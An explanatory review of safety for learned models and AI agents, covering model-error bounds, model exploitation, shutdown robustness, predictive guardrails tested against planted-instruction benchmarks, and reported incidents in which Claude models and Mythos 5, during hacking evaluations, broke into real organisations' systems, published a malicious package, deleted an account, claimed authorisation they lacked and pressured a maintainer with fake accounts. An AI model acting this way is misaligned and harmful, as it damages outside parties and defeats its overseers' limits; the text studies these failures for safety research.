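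*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tests whether withdrawal of care can distort what a program learns. Ren and Liao trained a network to imitate doctors' doses from a patient's measurements and earlier doses, then changed only the recorded lactate, a substance in the blood whose level guides sepsis treatment. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate is high, but the network's doses fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels. A second network, which did not receive earlier doses, increased its doses by about 10%. The first network scored better on both standard measures, imitation error and estimated value.

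Ren and Liao attribute the falling doses to patients who had moved to comfort care, which the records do not label. This is plausible, but they could not check it directly without labels, and the two networks also differed in how they were trained. They did not test the dead-end method, but its state network also takes the previous treatment as an input, so it could learn to recognise withdrawal of treatment in the same way.

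Two other papers try to allow for missing information. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) allows for treatments missing from the records, and reports that this may change the estimated value of treatment policies for 500 stays in MIMIC-III. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients have diabetes that is hidden from the program. Its method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, given a limit on how much the hidden condition can matter. Researchers can check that limit against the truth in a simulator, but have to assume it in a hospital.

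### If a flag ends treatment

A wrong label can cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for lung-failure patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients do not get it, and they die. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, its prediction falls to 0%. Better ECMO machines might meanwhile have saved some of these patients, but the hospital would never find out.

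Checking the model's accuracy may not reveal the harm. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone, and 80% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk patients survived. The hospital then stops treating high-risk patients, and their survival falls to 10%. If the groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.85 because survival now differs more between them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for a simple setting with two groups of patients. If everyone used to receive a treatment that helps both groups, and the hospital now reserves it for the group with the better prognosis, the AUC cannot fall.

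If a flag prompts staff to give treatment that saves the patient, the recovery counts as a false alarm, so a useful warning system can look inaccurate.

When staff withhold care from a patient labelled as beyond saving, nobody learns whether treatment would have helped, even if the label is right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases in which a prediction changes only how the predicted outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies after staff withdraw treatment.

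A perfectly accurate estimate would not settle when to stop treatment either. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, call thresholds such as a 1% or 0.1% chance of full recovery arbitrary, since a patient facing certain death may reasonably want a treatment that rarely works. They still think AI could help resolve disputes about futile treatment under certain conditions, for example by identifying the facts on which doctors and families disagree. The red-flag threshold in the 2021 study corresponds to a survival chance of up to 75%, so it could not justify stopping treatment.

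Fatemi and colleagues write that nobody should use the method on its own to exclude patients from treatment, for example by refusing to admit them, and that even a red flag is not a mathematical dead end. They intended the flags to alert doctors to a deteriorating patient and to narrow the treatments under consideration. They had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to assess its advice. Killian and colleagues repeat the warning and describe their version as a proof of concept that is not ready for immediate use.

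Balcarcel and colleagues suggest testing prediction models by randomly assigning some hospital units to use them. Such a trial could establish whether using the flags saves lives, but it could show that a flagged patient was beyond saving only if doctors also gave such patients the treatments that the records lack.

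## Checking actions against a learned model

The hospital program estimated the chance of death directly from records. Engineers can also use records to fit a learned model, or world model, which approximates the transition dynamics to predict what each action will do. An agent can plan inside this model as if it were the true table, or check each proposed action against the model before taking it. But the planner's proofs assume an exact table, and a learned model is only approximate.

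### How small errors grow

Suppose the delivery robot has a 1% chance of falling on each crossing, but its learned model puts that chance at zero. The model is nearly right about a single crossing. Over 100 crossings, it predicts no falls, while the true chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

That is the most damage a 1% error can do in 100 steps. The error here is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states (the total variation distance), taken at the state and action where it is largest. Many errors of this size do less harm. For example, a model may be wrong about which of two corridors the robot will drift into, but this stops mattering where the corridors rejoin.

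In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the limit by tracking the overlap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The overlap starts at 100%, and each step preserves at least 99% of it. Older proofs added up the errors instead, which gives a total error of 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns this into a statement about reward. It limits how far the value of a policy in the model can be from its value in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the model has the rewards right, its transition error is δ and the discount factor is γ. The original limit is

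γδ / (1 − γ)²,

and Lobel and Parr replace it with

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, which is also the highest possible total reward. For a 1% error, the original limit is 99 and the new one is 49.75, so a policy worth 100 in the model may be worth only about 50 in reality. Lobel and Parr show that their limit is the best possible, using a pair of environments much like the robot's. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the other, it has a 1% chance per step of slipping into a state that pays nothing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from how the model is trained.

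Model error affects the safety value more, because the safety value has no discount factor. If a policy has no risk in the model, its probability of avoiding harm for n steps in reality is at least (1 − δ)^n, which goes to zero as n grows, however small δ is. With an error of one in 100,000, the policy has at least a 99% chance of avoiding harm for 1,000 steps, but for a million steps the guaranteed minimum is below 0.01%. A state can therefore have a safety value of 1 in the model and 0 in reality, or the reverse. Anyone who uses a learned model to call a plan safe should also state for how long. The controller that widened its safe region avoided this problem by keeping every outcome it had not ruled out, but this made it much more cautious.

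The lemma also requires the model's largest error anywhere, which can rarely be determined from data. A robot that has taken the detour 1,000 times and has never crossed may have a model that predicts every recorded step correctly, but the model's prediction for crossing is a guess and could be completely wrong. The guess does no harm as long as the robot detours. But a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions whose value the model overestimates.

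### A model that puts plans in the wrong order

Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by comparing two sets of transition dynamics, such as a learned model's and the real environment's. The pair is exploitable if some policy π collects more reward than another policy π′ under one set of dynamics and less under the other.

A small error in the model can do more harm than a large one if it changes the robot's decision. Suppose again that a safe crossing saves the robot two minutes and a fall is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is below about 0.2%. If the true chance is 0.3% and the model's estimate is 0.1%, an error of only 0.2 percentage points, the robot crosses every time and loses the equivalent of about a minute per crossing on average. If the true chance is 10% and the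 estimate is 1%, an error of nine points, the robot still correctly goes through the kitchen.

The definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down by doing something they did not want. For example, if the designers reward the delivery robot for each arrival at the office, it can earn that reward by driving back and forth without parcels. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Model exploitation instead involves one reward and two sets of dynamics.

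*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. The proof keeps the true dynamics and adds a second reward function that favours whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. The reverse does not hold. If the reward depends only on the action and each policy always takes one fixed action, the dynamics make no difference, so a wrong model cannot mislead anyone about which policy is better. Two reward functions, however, can still rank the actions differently.

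### Why some pair is almost always in the wrong order

Suppose the robot passes a north landing and a south landing on each trip. Allowing for the risk of falls, crossing saves an average of 1 minute at the north landing and 2 minutes at the south one. The model's fall probabilities are slightly wrong, so in the model the savings are 1.1 and 2 minutes. The best policy is still to cross at both landings. But suppose one robot crosses only at the north landing, on every visit, and another crosses only at the south landing, on 52% of visits. In reality the north-only robot saves 1 minute per trip and the south-only robot saves 1.04. In the model the north-only robot saves 1.1 minutes and the south-only robot still saves 1.04, so the order is reversed.

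The general proof uses the same idea. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of crossing at each landing. At any point, the policy's value in reality has a direction of steepest increase, and so does its value in the model. Unless these directions coincide, moving the policy in some direction raises one value and lowers the other, and two nearby policies along that direction form a reversed pair. The model can therefore avoid every reversal only if the two directions of steepest increase coincide wherever they are defined. The paper proves that the two values then rank all policies identically. The proof relies on a policy's value being a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, which means that agreement in any small region extends to all policies.

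The theorem has two conditions. First, the model and reality must each give different values to at least some policies, and they must not rank all policies in the same order. Second, the set of policies must contain a small region in which every action probability can vary freely. Sets that meet this second condition include all policies that choose actions based on the current state, all policies within any fixed distance of the best reward, and all policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

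This result is weaker than "exploitable" suggests. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner would choose the worse policy in the pair. In the example with two landings, a planner using the model would still find the best policy.

Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite list of policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is a substitute reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. For example, it may give two policies the same value when the true reward separates them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee does not extend to transition models. Its counterexample has three policies, one of which collects the full reward, one none, and one something in between, whatever the dynamics. The guarantee fails only because every possible model ranks these policies correctly, which also means that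 no model can be exploited there. The counterexample is a reason to doubt that a general rule exists, but it isn't evidence that restricting an agent to a short list of policies is dangerous.

### How far ahead a model is good enough

Since some reversal is nearly always present, the paper asks when all reversals are small. Two sets of dynamics are ε-exploitable if there are two policies that they put in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a transition error of δ, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

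H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The proof uses the limit from Lobel and Parr. If one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one estimate is off by more than ε. The lemma rules this out for short horizons. The table gives the safe horizon in steps.

| Transition error δ | Reversals up to 1 allowed | Reversals up to 10 allowed |
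|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 1% | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.1% | 32.6 | 105.6 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 321.8 |

A model that is 100 times more accurate supports a horizon only about ten times longer. The paper offers √(ε/δ) as a simpler, slightly stricter rule. For a 1% error and an ε of 1, it gives 10 steps instead of 11.

The formula for H is tight. Suppose the robot can cross the landing on either of two tracks, one safe and one that drops it down the stairs on 1% of steps. If the model swaps the tracks, its error is only 1%, but any horizon longer than H produces a reversal larger than ε.

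These figures assume that the best step earns only one unit of reward more than the worst, which poorly describes safety problems. For the delivery robot, the penalty is 1 for a minute of driving and 1,000 for a fall, so the range is 999. A designer who wants no reversal larger than ten minutes needs an ε of about 0.01 on the paper's scale. With a 1% transition error, the safe horizon is then 1.6 steps. If no finite number of minutes can make up for a fall, the rule gives no horizon. The rule also requires a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, and a value for δ, which someone has to obtain without trying the dangerous actions.

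### Shutdown in a similar environment

Gunter and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about a different behaviour, shutting down promptly. They prove that agents that do this while coming close to the best reward in one environment also do so in a sufficiently similar one, unless the second environment has a state that allows them to play dead. Moving to the second environment raises the upper limit on their average time to shutdown by at most one step.

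They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric. Two states are close under this metric if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. The metric can compare environments with different numbers of states, so it covers more kinds of change than δ does. However, the theorem establishes only that some degree of similarity is enough, and Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted change may be extremely small.

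In a simpler case, the two environments have the same states, including the same shutdown states, and the transition error is at most δ. If a policy shuts down within N steps on average from every starting state in one environment, it takes at most N/(1 − δN) steps on average in the other. Keeping this bound below N + 1 requires an error below 1/(N(N + 1)), which is 0.9% for an agent that shuts down after ten steps and 0.01% for one that shuts down after 100. The safe horizon grew at the same rate, with a tenfold longer run requiring an error a hundred times smaller.

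Gunter and colleagues also consider a fixed policy, such as a language model that has finished training. The states are the model's internal numerical representations of the text it has read, together with facts about the world that it cannot observe, and the actions are the fragments of text it can produce. They assume that the model's output changes at a limited rate as the representation changes, and prove that, for small enough changes, the probability of eventually shutting down also falls at a limited rate. The limit is roughly the square of the number of steps the process takes to settle, multiplied by the number of shutdown states. If the process takes 100 steps to settle and there is one shutdown state, a total change of one in a million could lower the probability of shutdown by up to about one percentage point.

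| Result | How the environments may differ | Policies covered | Further assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation theorem | In any way that changes the ranking of policies | Any set that includes small variations in action probabilities | Same states, actions and rewards | Some pair of policies is in the wrong order |
| Safe horizon | Transition error of at most δ | Any set | Effective horizon of at most H | No pair is reversed by more than ε on both sides |
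| Gunter and colleagues, near-optimal policies | Rewards, transitions and number of states, by a small enough amount | All within ε/2 of the best reward | All within ε of the best shut down in the original; nothing resembles shutdown | Shutdown takes at most one more step on average |
| Gunter and colleagues, fixed policy | Transitions and representations of states, by a small enough amount | One known policy | Output changes at a limited rate | The probability of shutdown falls at a limited rate |

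Shutdown requires much less agreement between the environments than ranking every pair of policies correctly, so the results do not conflict. The shutdown result assumes that, in the original environment, any policy that takes too long to shut down falls short of the best reward by at least ε. A small change to the environment can reverse the ranking of two policies with nearly equal values, but it cannot lift a policy from ε below the best to within ε/2 of it. The shutdown result therefore depends heavily on this assumption. If the agent loses almost no reward by resisting shutdown, ε is tiny, and so is the permitted change.

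The conclusion also covers less than safety usually requires. Gunter and colleagues point out that an environment satisfies their definition if every step has a 1/N chance of ending in shutdown, whatever the agent does. An agent can also resist shutdown for a while and still satisfy the definition. Gunter and colleagues expect the result for fixed policies to become harder to use as language models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use, which moves its representations of the two further apart. An agent can also be wrong about whether it is in a test or in real use, as Claude models were when their testers told them that a live network was a simulation.

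### Language models that predict the consequences of actions

Nobody has a transition table for an office computer connected to the internet. Some developers of language-model agents, which use software by clicking, typing and running commands, therefore use a second language model as the world model. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's system Python to get one project running. The project works, but other services that depend on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. A guardrail that checks only for immediate danger would probably allow the upgrade.

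SafePred gives the world model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's recent steps and a list of safety policies. The world model predicts what will change on the screen and, separately, how the action will affect the rest of the task. It does not simulate future steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such predictions unreliable. It then lists the policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its action and its plan.

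Chen and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o with Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm is a set of tasks on a desktop computer, and they used the 100 that involve planted instructions or the agent's own misbehaviour. WASP tests whether an attacker can divert an agent by planting instructions on web pages. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that judges actions without predicting their later effects.

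| Measure | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, runs that followed the safety policies | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, tasks completed | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP, runs that followed the safety policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, tasks completed | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

These are large gains, especially because the agent also completed more tasks. SafePred used almost twice as many tokens (units of text) as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long, but it was no slower than HarmonyGuard.

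The evidence that foresight produced the gains is weaker. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve delayed harm, and the unguarded agent already followed the policies in 41 of them. With SafePred, it followed them in all 44. The paper also reports that SafePred completed 35% of these 44 tasks, but that is its result for all 100. It completed 24 of the other 56, which leaves 11 of the 44, or 25%, compared with ten for the unguarded agent. Most of the improvement therefore came from tasks with immediate dangers. Chen and colleagues write that existing tests contain too few delayed harms to assess predictive guardrails properly.

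### Three ways of using a prediction

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of having predictions from the effect of how agents use them. They compared agents with no predictions, agents that could consult a world model but ignore its answer, and agents whose actions had to pass the world model's check before taking effect. If the check blocked an action, the agent had to propose another, which was checked in the same way.

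The experiments tested four agent models in two environments. HarnessAudit has office-type workflows with rules about access and confidential information, and IS-Bench simulates household tasks. In most of the experiments, the same language model served as both agent and world model. The table gives scores in the order "no prediction / optional prediction / compulsory check". The workflow scores run from 0 to 100, and the household column gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the test confirmed that it had done so safely.

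| Agent model | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

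The compulsory check raised workflow safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. Compared with running without predictions, the check raised token use from 135,000 to about 850,000 per workflow and from 45,000 to 141,000 per household task.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional world model on household tasks, yet its score was 5.5 points lower than when the tool was unavailable. Unless the tool's mere presence affected the score, chance can produce differences of that size, so the household results for Qwen and GPT with the compulsory check show no clear effect.

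Predictions did little good when agents could choose whether to request them. Agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of workflows and in at most 16% of household tasks. In workflows, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded changes made an unsafe action safe. Qwen's workflow safety fell by 3.4 points when it could consult itself. It fell by 5.9 points when Zhao and colleagues used a Gemini model as the predictor and by 4.8 points when they used a DeepSeek model. In one workflow, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its material without checking further.

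### Predictions several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Given the history and a proposed action, each model predicted whether that action, or a particular later one up to five steps on, would break a safety rule. Several models missed many more risky actions when predicting later steps than when predicting the current one, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the risky ones.

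This resembles compounding model error, but the test does not isolate that effect. The decline was uneven, and one model, Qwen-AgentWorld, kept finding risks at a fairly constant rate. The predictor also had to guess the agent's future actions, whereas a planner chooses its own, so some of the decline may reflect uncertainty about the agent rather than its environment.

### Safety gains without useful predictions

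Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of predictions by corrupting it, using Qwen3.5-27B on the workflows with the compulsory check in place. When they replaced the world model's explanation with unrelated text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, to 88.6, and completion fell by 10.5 points, to 71.9. When they reversed the prediction, so that the check blocked actions predicted to be safe and passed those predicted to be risky, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7.

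Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain need not come from a correct prediction. In one experiment, unrelated text replaced only the explanation, and the check still received the original judgement of whether the action was risky. The check could therefore block the same dangerous actions, so the result mainly shows that the agent did not need the reasons. The other experiment, which reversed the prediction, gives stronger evidence, but about the safety score, which can be high because an agent gets almost nothing done and so breaks few rules, like the delivery robot that stays in its depot.

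Another experiment replaced the language model's predictions with real results by first running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for the predictions, and completion was 78.3, compared with 82.4. Knowing the exact effect of the next action therefore gave no advantage. The remaining violations came later in the run, from decisions that the one-step checks had not covered. The vehicle on the flood plain had the same problem when its planner looked only a few minutes ahead.

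These results weaken the claim that SafePred's gains came from predicting the future, since some of the gains may have come from blocking actions and making the agent try again. However, Zhao and colleagues did not rerun SafePred on its own tests, and their compulsory check follows only its general design. SafePred also raised task completion, which an agent cannot do by refusing to act.

### Where prediction did help

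*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that prediction itself helps. Its guardrail uses a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts how the next action will change it. The guardrail uses this prediction to estimate whether the action is dangerous now and whether the run is heading towards harm. The training rewards the network for preserving information about danger, not just for predicting the next state, which fits the view that improvements have to come from how people train the model.

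To test whether prediction helped, Lin and colleagues made a version of their guardrail that judged the current state instead of the predicted one. On a set of security tasks called ASSE-Security, it flagged about as many unsafe runs as the full version (76.1% against 77.2%), but it raised false alarms on 25.4% of safe runs, compared with 9.8% for the full version.

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, where risk builds up over several steps. It stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs. Each check took about 0.025 seconds. On the same test, SafePred flagged 37% of unsafe runs, raised false alarms on 44.4% of safe runs, and took more than seven seconds per check. The conditions were harder for SafePred than in its own tests because it judged recorded runs and could not help the agent revise its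 plan.

The test runs were separate from the training runs, but both came from SafetyDrift. Lin and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds on safe runs from SafetyDrift and kept them unchanged for three other tests. On AgentDojo, another set of tasks with planted instructions, the false-alarm rate rose to 29.4%. The SafetyDrift thresholds did not suit AgentDojo, although the designers could lower the rate by adjusting the thresholds to each new setting.

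Of the guardrails tested with a live agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard best balanced safety and usefulness, with a safety rate of 72.9% and 90.4% of the usefulness measure preserved. It can stop an action but does not suggest a replacement. Stopping is usually harmless when an agent is about to publish a file, but not for the vehicle on the flood plain.

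## Claude models told that a live network was a simulation

A guardrail that predicts the results of an action is of little use if it is wrong about whether the action can affect anything real. During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, several Claude models from the AI company Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. How much of the models' conduct does this false description of their environment explain?

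### Seven runs on the open internet

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the filters that normally block such work, because the aim was to measure what they could do. They were told in every prompt that there was no internet access, but never which systems were off limits. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

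Anthropic assessed four incidents in September 2026, which together involved seven runs.

| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the run studied most closely, deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
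| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software repository | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system that it took for part of the exercise | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
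| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for quitting did not work | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget of text |

Anthropic started looking for such incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three. In August, Anthropic found the fourth among transcripts that this scan had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. The rate of seven in 481 million is a poor measure of how a model behaves once it reaches real systems, because the total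 includes many runs that had nothing to do with hacking.

In all four incidents, the model had a harmless option. It could have stopped, or kept working on the exercise's own machines, and at worst the exercise would have gone unsolved. The safety value was therefore 1 whether the network was real or simulated, and the same policy was safe in both cases. An agent in front of the doors to Heaven and Hell has to know which environment it is in to avoid harm, but these models did not need to know whether the network was real. Even the Opus 4.6 version, which tried to quit eight times, could have done nothing until its budget ran out.

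### Deciding when the network might be real

Let p be the probability that the network is real, B the value of finishing the task and L the harm an action would do if the network is real. A model that maximises expected value acts when B exceeds pL. With B = 10, L = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the expected harm is 50, so the model does not act. It would act only if p were below 0.01.

A stricter rule, which the controller with a feasible zone also follows, forbids any action that would do harm in any environment the agent has not ruled out. Under this rule the model would never act here, because it can hardly prove through a network connection that everything at the other end is fake. It would refuse even if p were one in a million and the expected harm only 0.001. That much caution would keep many agents from acting at all, but in these tests it would only have left some exercises unsolved. If the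 model can ask its testers and then act only if the network is simulated, its expected gain is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus whatever it loses by asking.

Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned in a third way. Anthropic found five points at which the model responded to a sign that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Choosing a plan because it works in both cases makes p irrelevant to the decision, but the harm occurs only if the environment is real. This reasoning secures the gain of 10 but ignores the loss of 1,000, as if L were zero. Kosoy's delegating agent also looks for actions that are acceptable under every remaining hypothesis, but by that it means actions that cause no irreversible loss. The five remarks concerned practical steps, not harmful ones, so they are only weak evidence about how the model treated harm.

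Researchers replayed the run to an early point and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less". Going ahead at 5% makes sense only if attacking a real outsider is less than 20 times as bad as failing an exercise.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models believed, arguably with reason, that the systems they reached were simulated. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website may still be part of a simulation.

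By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment confirmed both, calling them biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

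The July account is right that it was reasonable to start with a low probability that the network was real, but that probability should change with the evidence. Suppose a model starts at 5% and sees something ten times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. Its estimate should rise to about 34%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength should raise it to 84%. If the model supposes that the simulation is perfect, however, its estimate never rises, because it would see exactly the same things in a perfect copy of the internet as on the real one. No observation can then count against the simulation, just as none could reduce the dogmatic agent's fear of leaving its routine. The internal research model eventually adopted this idea and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

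### The three models that Anthropic studied in depth

Anthropic's researchers mainly read each model's actions and written reasoning. They also interrupted replayed runs with questions and used resampling, rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it had just seen, and counting how often it repeated its action. They gave the early version of Opus 4.6 only a preliminary review.

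Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real network. When separate copies of the model were shown each result from the run on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model described a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In one of these cases, it noted that publishing the package on the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

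Stronger signs that the network was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. Researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, to make the network look more real. The share of replays in which the model remarked that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took steps outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the edit. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays. A model that maximised expected value with numbers close to those above would have stopped long before it was certain the network was real.

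Mythos 5's stated belief also depended on things other than evidence. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

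The internal research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests. It judged 31% of the evidence to be real, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time judged 66% to be real. It reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of this stage. The model stopped once it had recognised a real company, and Anthropic treated this in July as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

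The 5.5% figure has two possible readings, as with the delivery robot's staircase. If every stretch of ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions. If instead only 5.5% of runs are of a kind that stops, the rest might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The model stopped in every replay when researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real.

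Not knowing that the network was real explains less of Opus 4.7's conduct than of the other models'. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also said that it had permission. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business did not change its conduct. A notice on the company's system that access was not allowed reduced its activity there from about 69% of replays to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the activity to zero.

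So Opus 4.7 was uncertain about whether it had permission. When researchers asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. With the same B and L, the expected harm of continuing is 250 and the benefit is 10. Continuing would be right only if the harm were less than four times as bad as an unsolved exercise. The model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had.

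Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with two interpretability tools. One translates the activity into sentences, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the first tool's output described something real. The second tool detected activity associated with words such as "perhaps" slightly more often in those passages than in comparison text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). This might mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. However, the first tool can produce false descriptions. It may also only have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing where the output included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

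### A test with the internet open on purpose

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a test where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so a mistaken connection cannot be the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

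The testers accidentally made the exercise harder than they intended. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to think that no solution existed within the rules, but it also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI wrote in August that it could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", although the model still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

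In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) announced a study of the causes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Their experiment relied on the summaries that a model on a long task periodically writes to replace its history. Mythos 5's summaries called real people "personas", which made an earlier guess look like an established fact. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral language, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real, and then let the model continue in a simulator.

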